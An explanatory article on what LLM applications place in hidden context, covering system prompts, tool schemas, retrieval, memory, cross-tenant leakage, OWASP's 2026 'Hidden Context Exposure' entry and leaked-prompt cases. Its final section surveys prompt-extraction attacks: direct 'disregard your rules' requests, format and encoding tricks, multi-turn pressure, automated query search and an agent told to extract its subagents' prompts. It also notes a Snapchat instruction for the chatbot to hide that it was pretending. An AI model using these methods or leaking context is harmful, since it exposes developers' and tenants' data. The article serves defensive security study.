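# What LLM applications hold in their context: system prompts, credentials, retrieved documents, tool outputs and leakage between tenants

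## What an LLM application puts in its context

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a text and produces a likely continuation of it. Companies usually give customers an application built around a model, such as a support assistant, a coding tool or a search tool for a firm's own files, rather than the bare model. For every request, the application assembles a text and sends it to the model. This whole text is the *context*, and the user's latest message may be only a small part of it. The part that the application does not show to the user is the *hidden context*. It often contains information that someone would want to obtain, such as business rules, customers' records, passages from contracts and occasionally a password.

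The model itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. An assistant can refer back to a message of ten minutes ago only because the application has sent that message again, and it can quote a firm's internal travel policy only because the application has looked the policy up and pasted it in. (Models also reproduce some of their training data, but that is a different kind of leak, and the developer of an application usually has little hand in it.)

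### How the application assembles a request

The *system prompt* usually comes first. It holds the developer's standing instructions, such as what the assistant is for, what tone it should take, which subjects it should refuse, and when it should pass the user to a human. The developer writes it once, and the application repeats it before every user's message.

The tool definitions come next. Beretta, Carlock and Pease define a tool as a function that an LLM can call, which may do anything from fetching data to turning on a server or adjusting a thermostat. To call a tool, the model only writes out its name and the values to pass to it, in an agreed format. The application recognises the format, runs the tool, adds the result (the *tool output*) to the context and sends the model a new request. For the model to write a correct call, the context must contain each tool's name, purpose and parameters,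 which developers call its schema. One question from a user can lead to several rounds of calls, and the context grows with each round.

Many applications also search a document collection for passages relevant to the question, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Beforehand, software cuts every document into *chunks*, passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A separate model turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. A *vector store* holds the embeddings. When a question arrives, the application turns it into an embedding too, finds the chunks whose embeddings are most similar, and copies their text into the context. This search doesn't check whether the person asking is allowed to read those chunks, so the developer has to add a separate permission check.

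Some assistants add a memory, which consists of notes about the user that the application saved in earlier sessions and loads at the start of a new one. The conversation so far comes next, followed by the new message.

### A support assistant with two client firms

Corvane, an invented company, sells invoicing software and runs one support assistant for all its clients. Its clients include Alder Freight, a haulage firm, and Birch Dental, a chain of clinics. Each is a *tenant*, one of several customer organisations that share the same running system. Sharing saves money because Corvane has only one deployment to maintain, but it also means that only Corvane's software keeps Alder's data away from Birch's staff.

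The assistant has a system prompt, a document index, a ticket-lookup tool and a memory store. All clients share the index, which contains Corvane's manuals and files the clients have uploaded, such as setup notes, price lists and contracts. The lookup tool searches Corvane's database of support cases. It signs in with a *service account*, an identity that belongs to the application rather than a person. This account can read every client's tickets, which no employee of Alder or Birch can do.

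Dana, a clerk in Alder's accounts department, asks why last night's invoice export failed. By the time the model writes its answer, it has received roughly this:

| Part, in order | What it holds for Dana's question | Where the application got it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's role and tone; the largest refund it may offer; when to call in a human; an instruction to discuss only the user's own firm | Corvane's developers |
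| Tool definitions | The ticket lookup: its purpose and its parameters (client, ticket number, keywords) | Corvane's developers |
| Memory | Dana works in accounts, likes short answers, and last month asked about a disputed fuel surcharge | The memory store |
| Retrieved chunks | Two passages from the export manual; one passage from Alder's setup notes, naming its bank and its file server | The shared document index |
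| Conversation history | Dana's earlier question of the morning and the reply | The session's log |
| User message | The question about the failed export | Dana |
| Tool output | Two tickets on failed exports, with the names and telephone numbers of the staff who opened them and a comment by a Corvane engineer | The ticket database, through the service account |

Products order these parts differently, and some put retrieved text in the user's message or deliver it as tool output. Dana sees her own messages and the replies. The other rows are hidden context.

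### One sequence of tokens

Software first joins all the parts of the context into a single sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. Markers in the sequence show where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins. If the sequence is x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the model computes P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The application's software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the computation again until the answer is complete. Any token in the sequence can affect the result, and the formula has no term for who wrote a token or who is entitled to read it.

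The role labels still affect a model's behavior, because developers train models to give the system prompt precedence over the user and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. Models mostly comply, but this is a learned tendency, whereas a file system denies access to a user who lacks permission, however the user phrases the request. In a ReversingLabs article, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo attributed prompt injection to the fact that "instructions and data share one channel, the context window".

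The names of the parts may carry different priorities, as Eric (2026) points out in *Hidden Context Exposure*, part of a Chinese-language series on LLM security, but they don't keep anything secret. "Hidden" means only that the product's interface doesn't display the material. Material that the application leaves out of the request cannot leak from it, but the model may reproduce anything the application includes.

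Text from the context may appear in the model's visible answer or in the arguments of a tool call, such as the search terms of a web query or the body of an email. The tool call can contain this text even when the visible answer looks harmless. Protecting one part of the context also does not protect the others. In a security test of a real support assistant, El Yadini (2026, *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*) never obtained the system prompt, but did obtain tool calls with their arguments, retrieved documents with their metadata and the output of the assistant's safety classifier.

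### The contents as assets

The severity of a disclosure depends on what the recipient can learn from it. OWASP, the foundation that publishes a widely used list of LLM risks, has adopted this standard, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. A dull passage that reveals a client's discount can do more harm than a block of configuration that looks alarming. The inventory for Corvane's assistant follows.

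| Content | Whose it is | Who would want it | Harm if it gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Corvane | Competitors; users looking for a way round a rule | A rival copies the design; users learn the refund limit and argue up to it |
| Tool definitions | Corvane | Anyone preparing an attack on the assistant | Exact names and parameters to aim at |
| Credentials, wherever a developer has left them | Corvane or the provider of the connected service | Nearly any attacker | Direct use of the connected service, without the assistant |
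| Retrieved chunks | The firm that wrote the document | The other tenant; a competitor; a colleague without reading rights | Prices, contract terms and personal data reach the wrong people; Corvane breaks its contract with the client |
| Tool output | The client, and the people named in the tickets | Fraudsters; the other tenant | Names, numbers and a current fault make a convincing fraudulent telephone call |
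| Memory | The individual user | Colleagues; outsiders | A profile that no single conversation would have given |
| Conversation history and user message | The user and the user's employer | Colleagues; outsiders | Whatever the user pasted in, sometimes including documents from elsewhere |

SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page for developers, gives three scenarios that illustrate the rows on the prompt, tools and credentials. In the first, a system prompt contains a rule that sends customers with a certain tier code to a premium agent. An attacker who learns the code and the agent's name can pose as a premium customer. In the second, a prompt or tool definition contains a key to an outside service, and the attacker takes the key and uses the service directly. In the third, the attacker reads the tool schemas, which contain no secrets, and learns which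 functions to target and what to pass to them. The scenarios are constructed and don't show how often such attacks happen, but each follows from how the parts of an application fit together.

Corvane fully owns only the items at the top of the table. Most of the material that would do serious damage if leaked belongs to its clients or their staff, who did not choose what goes into the context and cannot inspect it.

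### Who might get at it

A *curious or competing user* has an ordinary account and a chat window. They may be an Alder employee who wonders what the assistant's instructions are, or someone at a rival software firm who has signed up for a trial. They can send as many messages as the service allows and read every reply. If Corvane has scoped its data properly, they can obtain only the system prompt, the tool definitions and material they were already entitled to see.

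An *outsider who can plant text* needs no account, only a way to get words in front of the model. The outsider uses *prompt injection*, which is text in the context that makes the model act against the intent of the developer or the user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* also counts input from legitimate users that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, so prompt injection need not be malicious. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists some of the places where such text can enter: a web page that the system consults, an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, a bug report that a user pastes in, and automated messages from the chat services Slack or Discord. For Corvane, it could be a support ticket that arrives by email and later appears in the lookup tool's results.

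The model's answer goes to Dana's screen, so an outsider who plants text still needs a way to collect the data. Such a route out of the context is called an *exfiltration channel*. Willison named two kinds, images that the user's software fetches from an address the model has written, and any tool that can make a web request.

For Alder, *another tenant* means someone with a valid account at Birch Dental, another paying client, who wants the data Corvane holds for Alder. That person may get it if the index search or the ticket lookup does not check which firm is asking, or if systems that both firms share mix up their data. Security engineers call this *cross-tenant leakage*. If the search covers every client's files, a plainly worded question about fuel surcharges, which dental clinics don't pay, may be enough to bring up Alder's documents.

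Some leaks happen without an adversary. Suppose Birch's setup notes describe the same export fault that Dana is asking about. Their embedding is close to that of her question, so the index returns them, and the model quotes the name of Birch's bank in its answer. This is *mis-scoped retrieval*, a search over more documents than the requesting user may read. Where the files were originally stored, an *access-control list* recorded which people and groups could open each one. That record does not automatically follow the text into the index. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* warns that standard chatbot interfaces do not carry data permissions over to the vector layer. Wiz sells security products and has an interest in the warning, but a similarity search does work without permissions. Such a leak is also hard to spot afterwards, because in the log it looks like a clerk asking an ordinary question and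 getting a useful answer.

### From "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure"

Practitioners have recently adopted broader terms for what an application puts in its context. Developers and security teams use the "Top 10" lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, as checklists. The seventh entry in its 2025 list for LLM applications, dated 17 November 2024, was System Prompt Leakage (OWASP, 2024). In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition in which that entry became Hidden Context Exposure and moved to eighth.

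The old name suggested only that an attacker obtains the system prompt and learns its instructions. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new entry also covers developer instructions, tool and function schemas, policy text supplied by a RAG pipeline or configuration store, and anything else in the context window that the end user does not see. SecureFlag's definition includes inferring or reconstructing this material as well as extracting it. Under that definition, a user who works out Corvane's refund limit by watching which requests the assistant refuses has exposed hidden context without seeing its text. OWASP advises assuming that attackers can discover all of this material and treating none of it, including the system prompt, as secret.

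OWASP rates the severity of hidden context exposure anywhere from informational to critical, because it regards exposure mainly as an amplifier of other failures. An attacker who knows the assistant's rules can make a prompt injection more precise, and knowing its tools helps the attacker exploit what OWASP calls excessive agency, meaning that the system can do more than its task requires. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes the accompanying diagram, a target with three rings. The outer ring, where attacks enter, contains prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoned data or models. Hidden context exposure is in the middle ring, with weaknesses in vector stores, poor handling of outputs and excessive agency. The centre contains the harms, which are stolen data, runaway consumption of resources, and misinformation.

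The eighth entry covers only some of the ways context can leak. A leaked password counts as Sensitive Information Disclosure, the second entry. Faults in the vector store fall under the ninth, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and software that automatically fetches an image named in the model's output falls under the tenth, Improper Output Handling. No entry is named for cross-tenant leakage. A team at Corvane that looked only at the eighth entry would miss the leak between Birch and Alder.

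The ranking method is also new. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' votes. This time the vote carried 75% of the weight and a record of incidents the other 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). It reports 6,639 incidents, drawn from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Other accounts cite 7,714, which Invicti explains is the total OWASP collected, including incidents without enough detail to classify.

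In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, described the change as a test of the community's expertise against real incidents. By incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, yet it kept first place. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams fight injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they also omit injections that nobody noticed or that a firm dealt with quietly. Leaks of hidden context are probably under-reported too, since a user who coaxes out a system prompt has little reason to file a vulnerability report. Eighth place therefore largely reflects what practitioners worry about and doesn't measure how often context leaks.

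Accounts also differ on the publication date. OWASP's page for the document gives 3 August 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine gives 4 August. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, checked the site twice and found the likely reason: on 5 August the cover showed 4 August, but by 12 August the document's date field read "to be determined". On both days OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, which may help keep the older name in use.

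OWASP's list covers the model as a component inside an application. A separate OWASP list for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, covers models that can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause downstream effects. Even Corvane's simple support assistant, with one lookup tool and a store of notes about Dana, falls under both.

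## What system prompts contain and what disclosure costs

The system prompt is the best-documented part of the hidden context, because hobbyists have extracted hundreds of prompts from commercial products and posted them online. RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 Washington Post article on them by Kevin Schaul. The article featured prompts that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, had extracted from the most popular chatbots. The prompts ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek account of the article.

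### What takes up the words

In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies and sorted each paragraph by its main function. About 58% of the words concerned tools and how to use them. Formatting and style took up 12%, memory and context 7%, safety 5% and the assistant's identity 3%. These figures are rough because the sorting relied on keywords, and only 35 of the 48 paragraphs checked were in the right category.

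In.gr reports that most instructions in Johnson's prompts concern personality or company policy. Breunig's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* reports that nearly 80% of a 16,739-word prompt for Anthropic's chatbot is about tools. The two findings are compatible if the first is based on a count of rules and the second on a count of words. A rule about tone takes one line, whereas the description of a single search tool in the prompt Breunig examined runs to more than 1,700 words.

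Much of this evidence comes from Johnson, who extracted the prompt that Breunig examined and whose collection supplied more than half of the files that Patsakis and colleagues used. A model may also skip or invent passages when it recites its prompt. Anthropic publishes some of its prompts, so Patsakis and colleagues could compare five extracted versions with the official ones. For four models, the extracted text contained between 76% and 94% of the official text's five-word sequences, but for the fifth it contained 38%. Reported lengths also differ. Patsakis and colleagues counted 17,501 words in the prompt for Claude Fable 5, while AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us* (2026) gives around 25,000.

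Most applications have much shorter prompts than the big chatbots. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 prompts, 1,107 of them from single-purpose chatbots such as a German tutor for beginners. Those 1,107 averaged about 2,800 characters, or a few hundred words. They covered the same seven topics as the long prompts, from the assistant's role to safety rules and the quality of answers, but gave more of their space to the role. Corvane's support prompt would probably look more like these shorter prompts. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts inside application code, found that only 18% of instructions stated the main task. The rest were supporting rules, such as those on style, format and constraints.

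### What a reader gains from each part

**Persona and style.** An attacker gains little from instructions about persona and style. Snapchat's developers told its My AI chatbot to act as the user's friend and not to admit that it was pretending, according to the text in Rickard's *A List of Leaked System Prompts*. OpenAI told its coding tool Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were relevant, apparently because ChatGPT had kept bringing up goblins. Competitors can copy such fixes, and journalists can quote them. The Snapchat text also included the user's town and local time, so a system prompt may contain personal data if the application fills in details for each user.

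**Business rules and limits.** Disclosing these rules lets users learn how far they can push the application and lets competitors learn how the company treats its customers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just (accidentally) shared all of its secret rules* reports that in 2024 ChatGPT disclosed a set of instructions to a user who had only typed a greeting. One instruction limited the chatbot to a single image per request, even if the user asked for more. Some users then wrote prompts telling it to ignore that limit.

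**Refusal criteria.** The wording of a rule helps an attacker phrase a request that falls just outside it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and code execution. An attacker who has read it can write an injection aimed at those three rules. But extracted prompts may contain fewer such rules than people assume. Patsakis and colleagues found 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "never" or "critical", of which 639 concerned tool use and 56 concerned harmful content. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a copy of the prompt doesn't reveal what that training covered.

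**Roles and permissions.** A system prompt may state that administrators can change any user's record. An attacker who reads this can gain the same access by convincingly claiming to be an administrator, if the model judges roles from what people type. If the server takes the role from the login instead, the attacker learns only that administrator accounts are worth stealing.

**Tool names and parameters** give an attacker exact targets, as the SecureFlag scenarios showed. The instructions around them can also reveal where the tools fail. Breunig quotes an instruction not to assume that a colleague with a certain first name has the email address of another person with that name. Developers usually write such a warning only after something has gone wrong. An attacker could look for cases the warning doesn't cover, and a competitor could use it to avoid the same mistake.

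**Internal endpoints and system details.** An endpoint is an address at which a service accepts requests. Disclosing it does serious damage if the service accepts requests from anyone who can reach it, and much less if the service checks each caller. OWASP adds that knowing the name of a database product lets an attacker prepare an SQL injection, input that the database runs as a command. Passwords and keys would be more useful to an attacker than any of this, but Patsakis and colleagues found none. A scanning tool flagged four of their files, but on inspection these contained only instructions about handling credentials.

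### The bank's transaction limit

OWASP's best-known example is a banking chatbot whose system prompt states that a user may transact $5,000 a day and borrow $10,000 in total. The entry warns that an attacker who learns these limits can exceed them. But knowing the limits isn't enough to exceed them, and the example doesn't explain how an attacker would do so. The danger depends on what enforces the limits.

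Suppose the bank's transfer tool accepts any amount, and the developers rely on the model to refuse requests above $5,000. A customer asks to send $9,000 and mentions an exception that the branch has supposedly approved. If the model treats the exception as valid, it calls the tool and the money leaves the account. The leaked limit helped the customer slightly by showing which rule to argue against, but the customer could have found it by asking. If the limit is a multiple of $100 and no higher than $10,000, there are 100 possibilities. Each truthful answer to "may I send this much?" can rule out about half of them, so seven answers are enough.

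Now suppose the payment server checks the limit instead. It takes the customer's identity from the login, looks up the amount already sent that day, and carries out a new transfer only if the day's total would stay at or below $5,000. The customer's story may still convince the model, but the server rejects any transfer over the limit. The leak then discloses a number that the bank probably prints in its terms and conditions. OWASP likewise concludes that, in general, the fault lies in leaving authorisation to the model, and disclosure only makes that fault easier to find.

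Some numbers, however, are useful only while they are secret. Corvane's server could cap refunds at $200, but a customer who had read the cap would still ask for $200 when $50 would have settled the complaint. A fraudster who knows the amount at which a bank's staff review a payment can stay just below it. The developer should keep such numbers out of the context as well as enforce them on the server. A separate program can decide on the refund and return only its decision. A customer might still estimate the cap through repeated requests, but each request would leave a record.

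### Whether to treat the prompt as a secret

OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Its main argument is that users can infer most of the restrictions from the assistant's behaviour, as with Corvane's refund limit. No instruction to the model can prevent this without making the assistant useless. Developers often tell the model to keep its prompt secret anyway. Neumann and colleagues cite Microsoft training material in which the deployed model must decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". Patsakis and colleagues found some defence against injection in the prompts of 35 of the 62 companies, but in most of these the only defence was an order not to disclose the prompt. These prompts still leaked. The collection consists almost entirely of leaked prompts, so it can't show how often such an order works,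 but it does show that developers can't rely on one.

The opposing view is that a long prompt is worth protecting because of the work that went into it. *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025), which proposes a defence against extraction, describes the prompt as the "secret sauce" that turns a general model into a specialised product. It points to online marketplaces where people sell prompts, and warns that a copied prompt could let a rival replicate a whole service. OWASP's point about inference doesn't fully answer this view, because a user can discover a limit with seven questions but can't reconstruct 20,000 words of tested tool instructions that way. Many of those instructions exist because the developer found and fixed a failure, and someone who copies the text gets the fixes without doing that work.

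How much a rival would gain is less clear. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy also occur in the prompt of another assistant, Cline, and the sentence introducing the assistant is identical except for the name. So companies seem to find other companies' wording useful. Cline is open source, so nobody had to extract its prompt. But Patsakis and colleagues also found pairs of coding assistants, such as Devin and Amp, whose prompts were very similar in meaning and shared almost no wording. Competitors building the same kind of product can apparently arrive at similar instructions independently. Much of a long prompt also describes tools that a rival doesn't have, and the text goes out of date quickly. Across Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models, each release added and removed about 1,300 words in total.

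Some companies publish their system prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI as publishers, and found no transparency on system prompts for frontier systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praised Anthropic for sharing past as well as current versions, but regretted that it doesn't do the same for Claude Code and Cowork. Publication lets outsiders see what a company changes and when. Neumann and colleagues could trace xAI's edits over a week in July 2025, when the company added and removed instructions about politically incorrect answers. Users appear to want this access. According to RC Trust, 89% of the 109 people in Neumann and colleagues' survey wanted more transparency about system prompts.

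Anthropic's example supports OWASP only in part, because the company does not publish most of the text. In the five pairs of prompts that Patsakis and colleagues compared, the official versions averaged 3,080 words and the extracted ones 20,215. Safety made up about a third of the official text and 9% of the extracted text, while tools made up 17% of the official text and 57% of the extracted text. Anthropic evidently regards its rules of conduct as safe to publish, but it withholds most of its tool instructions, which a competitor would have the most trouble inferring.

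OWASP has the better case on security, since even a valuable prompt can leak, and a control that fails when someone reads the prompt is a poor control. A company can still claim its prompt as commercial property. It can restrict access and forbid copying in its terms, while building the application as though every user had already read the prompt. There is little public evidence of how much money a leaked prompt has cost anyone.

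### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

One company has asked a court to treat its system prompt as a trade secret. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical professionals, sued the Canadian firm Pathway Medical in Massachusetts in February 2025. It accused Pathway and its co-founder Louis Mullie of dozens of prompt injection attacks to obtain its system prompt. It also alleged that Pathway posed as a medical provider in Florida to get past the restriction on who could use the service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025).

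US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Competitors may discover the secret by reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, but not by misrepresentation. OpenEvidence called its prompt a proprietary and extremely valuable asset. Pathway replied in June 2025 that questioning a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, as JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* reports. It also argued that OpenEvidence had failed to identify a trade secret in its prompt, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. Bloomberg Law added that if a model gives up information easily, that may be evidence the information was never secret. The alleged impersonation could therefore matter a great deal, because even if a service that anyone can question is hard to call secret, using a false identity to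 pass an access check looks more like improper means.

The Pathway case ended before a court settled any of this. Doximity, another company that OpenEvidence was suing, bought Pathway. In October 2025 OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit without prejudice, so it can bring the claims again. It planned to pursue them in the Doximity case instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), that complaint also accuses a competitor of posing as a medical professional and using prompt injection to seek the system prompt.

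### Disclosure without the model

System prompts can leak through ordinary web software as well as through extraction from a model, which the next section covers. Open WebUI is a chat interface that organisations can run on their own servers, where administrators write a system prompt for each model. After any user logged in, the browser automatically requested a list of available models, and the server's reply included those prompts. An ordinary user could read them by inspecting the web traffic, without sending the model a message. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the problem 6.5 out of 10 and lists version 0.8.9 as the fix.

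The advisory cites OWASP's entry on system prompt leakage, although that entry says the prompt shouldn't count as a secret. The server was still at fault, because it sent administrators' settings to people who didn't need them and would have exposed anything else an administrator had typed into that field. Training the model not to reveal its instructions would not have prevented this. The advisory's remedy is to send ordinary users only the model's name and other non-sensitive details.

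In October 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that Meta had left instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot in the code of its public help pages. The privacy company Redact had checked 545 pages and found 102 hidden blocks on about 80 of them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скандальний злив коду*. The blocks didn't appear on screen, but anyone could read them in the page's source code. Their label included the term "LLMInclude", which suggests that Meta's software added each block to the chatbot's context together with the help article. If so, the blocks were policy text that the application retrieved when needed, which OWASP's 2026 entry on hidden context covers alongside the system prompt.

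The blocks contained no passwords, but their disclosure embarrassed Meta. One instruction forbade the chatbot to recommend contacting a data protection authority when a user complained about deleting an account. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) reports that another barred it from citing European, Brazilian or Californian privacy law, even if the user had raised the subject. WhatsApp's spokesman blamed a technical error and said the company wanted its chatbot to give advice about WhatsApp rather than legal advice. Meta removed the text after WIRED's enquiry, but archived copies of the pages remain online.

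Many of the other instructions were harmless or protective, such as one telling the chatbot not to suggest that a child give a false age. TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste* also points out that Redact found the rules but not the conversations, so we don't know how often the chatbot withheld this information from a real user. Moving the checks to a server, as in the bank example, would not have prevented the criticism of Meta, because people objected to the rules themselves.

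## How system prompts are extracted and how defences perform

The usual way to obtain a system prompt is to get the model to write it out. Users did this by hand with Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023, and researchers soon began studying it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, first posted in 2023, tried simple text attacks on many models and recovered secret prompts with high precision, according to Jawad and Brunel. In later work from 2024, PLeak automated the search for attack queries, Raccoon collected 14 types of extraction request into a benchmark, and output2prompt reconstructed prompts from ordinary answers without asking for them.

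### How the attacks work

The simplest attack is a *direct request*. The attacker asks for the instructions, or tells the model to disregard its rules and repeat whatever came before the message. This takes one message in an ordinary chat window, and it works because the prompt sits in the same token sequence as the request and developers train models to do what users ask. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to show its system prompt so that they could compare it with those of its subagents, the helper models that handle parts of a job. Claude Code immediately disclosed 6,973 tokens. The subagents refused at first, but disclosed theirs after the researchers told Claude Code to use extraction strategies on them.

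An attacker can disguise the same request with a *change of format or encoding*, asking the model to present its instructions as a configuration file, a translation or a cipher. Refusal training mostly teaches models to recognise plain requests for disclosure, so they can mistake this one for a routine formatting task. The attack still takes only one message, provided the model can write the format. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, found that one extra word in the name of the format consistently raised the success rate.

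*Multi-turn pressure* spreads the request over a conversation. An attacker might ask what the assistant can help with, then what it has to decline, then for the exact wording of the rule it just mentioned. Each question looks harmless, and a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers. The attacker needs more patience and a session that keeps its history. Zheng and colleagues drew up 14 single-message and 14 multi-message strategies. Some use unusual formats, and others use persuasion, such as claiming authority or following a small request with a larger one. On defended models, the multi-message strategies did 40% better than the single-message ones.

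With *automatically optimised queries*, software looks for the wording. PLeak uses shadow models, which are stand-ins that the attacker runs privately. Since the attacker has written the stand-in's system prompt, the software can score how much of it each candidate query recovers, improve the best candidates and then send them to the real application. This takes computing power but few messages to the target. Other methods learn from the target's replies. Zheng and colleagues' software agent, JustAsk, chooses its next strategy *s* by the highest value of

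r̄ₛ + √2 · √(ln N / nₛ)

where r̄ₛ is the strategy's success rate so far, nₛ the number of times the agent has tried it, and N the number of attempts in total. Suppose the agent has made ten attempts. One strategy has worked six times out of nine and scores 0.67 + 0.72 = 1.38, while another has failed in its only trial and scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15. The agent gives the second strategy another chance, because one failure says little about it. The list of strategies stays fixed, and the agent learns only which to use on a given target.

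*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ExtraHerO, which extracts long system prompts one part at a time. It starts from a template of what an agent's prompt usually contains: a role, a workflow, an output format, tools and constraints. After each reply, one model identifies what is still missing from the current part, and another writes the next query to obtain it. The software stops when replies bring few new words. It restarts when the text keeps changing although the search is no longer changing direction, which the researchers take as a sign that the target is fabricating text. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals but must send many queries, which a service may notice or limit.

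The last family, *inference from ordinary outputs*, doesn't involve requesting the prompt, so the target has nothing to refuse. output2prompt sends a few harmless questions and passes the answers to a second model, which writes the system prompt most likely to have produced them. The result is usually a rough description. On Li and colleagues' 150 prompts, output2prompt recovered less than 1% of the important terms.

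### Measuring an extraction

Suppose Corvane's system prompt consisted of these 17 words:

> Never offer refunds above $200. Transfer angry customers to a human. Discuss only the user's own firm.

An attacker gets this out of the assistant:

> Reimbursement stops at $200; anyone upset goes through to staff; other companies' affairs are off limits.

The attacker now knows all three rules, but *exact match*, which requires the two texts to be identical, counts this as a failure. *Approximate overlap* does too. A common version, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps, and divides its length by the length of the prompt. Here the series is "$200 … to", so the score is 2/17, or about 0.12. Jawad and Brunel count an extraction as successful above 0.9. A copy whose only error was giving the limit as $900 would score 16/17,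 or 0.94, and pass, even though the limit is the most useful number.

*Semantic similarity* compares the embeddings of the two texts, so a paraphrase can score highly. Evaluators may also ask another language model to judge whether the extracted text preserves the meaning. Results can differ widely between measures. When Jawad and Brunel sent 22 polite requests to an undefended GPT-5-mini holding application-style prompts, the average success rate was 0% when measured by overlap and 54% when judged by a language model.

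In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent reads a user's calendar. A version of its prompt that told it to refuse every step scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while a restructured version with roughly the right meaning scored 27. They therefore added a keyword score, the share of the prompt's roles, tool names, technical terms and constraints that the extraction contains. This score often disagrees with semantic similarity. Against MobileAgent, which operates a phone, one older attack scored 74 out of 100 for similarity and zero for keywords, probably because the extracted text resembled a generic assistant prompt and contained nothing specific to MobileAgent.

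### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model can invent a convincing system prompt, and an attacker facing a live product doesn't have the true text to compare it with, as a laboratory evaluator does. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked developers to confirm the extracted prompts when they could reach them. Otherwise, they sent the same query ten times and required at least seven answers with the same content, which two researchers then reviewed separately. Zheng and colleagues compared extractions from repeated uses of one strategy and from different strategies, and required an average similarity of 0.7. An attacker can run the same consistency checks and can also test a rule directly. If the extracted text puts Corvane's refund limit at $200, the attacker can ask for $250 and see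 whether the application refuses.

Consistent output rules out random invention, but a model can also invent the same text every time. This possibility weakens Zheng and colleagues' main result, that all 41 commercial models they tested revealed their system prompts within 20 attempts each. The researchers accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. A model accessed this way normally receives only the instructions the caller sends, so some of the 41 may have had little hidden text to reveal. Eleven models named the wrong developer as their own, which suggests that at least part of their output was invented. Nearly all the extracted texts also included a description of the model as helpful, honest and harmless, which almost any model would produce when describing itself.

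The Claude Code result is better supported. The software that users install contains the subagents' prompts, so the researchers could compare one extracted prompt with the original. The wording differed, but the semantic similarity was 0.94.

### Results from live products, formats and agents

Yang and colleagues ran the largest test on real products. They took 200 applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze, and used attack queries that security communities had already published. By their count, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked (89%), with rates between 81% and 93.5% by platform. Anyone could probably have done the same by copying the published queries. All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem as medium severity, while OpenAI's public policy is that such model behaviour fits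 poorly into a bug bounty programme.

To isolate the effect of format, Sahu and colleagues wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive information and kept the 46 that models did not reveal when asked directly. They then sent the same request to seven models, changing only the name of the format. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B, none of them a flagship model of 2026. When the request named YAML, a plain-text format for configuration files, between 50% and 96% of the prompts leaked, depending on the model. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest rate with YAML but leaked only 9% of prompts in Base64 encoding and 7% in Morse code. Configuration formats leave the words readable and resemble the work that models routinely do, which may explain their higher leak rates.

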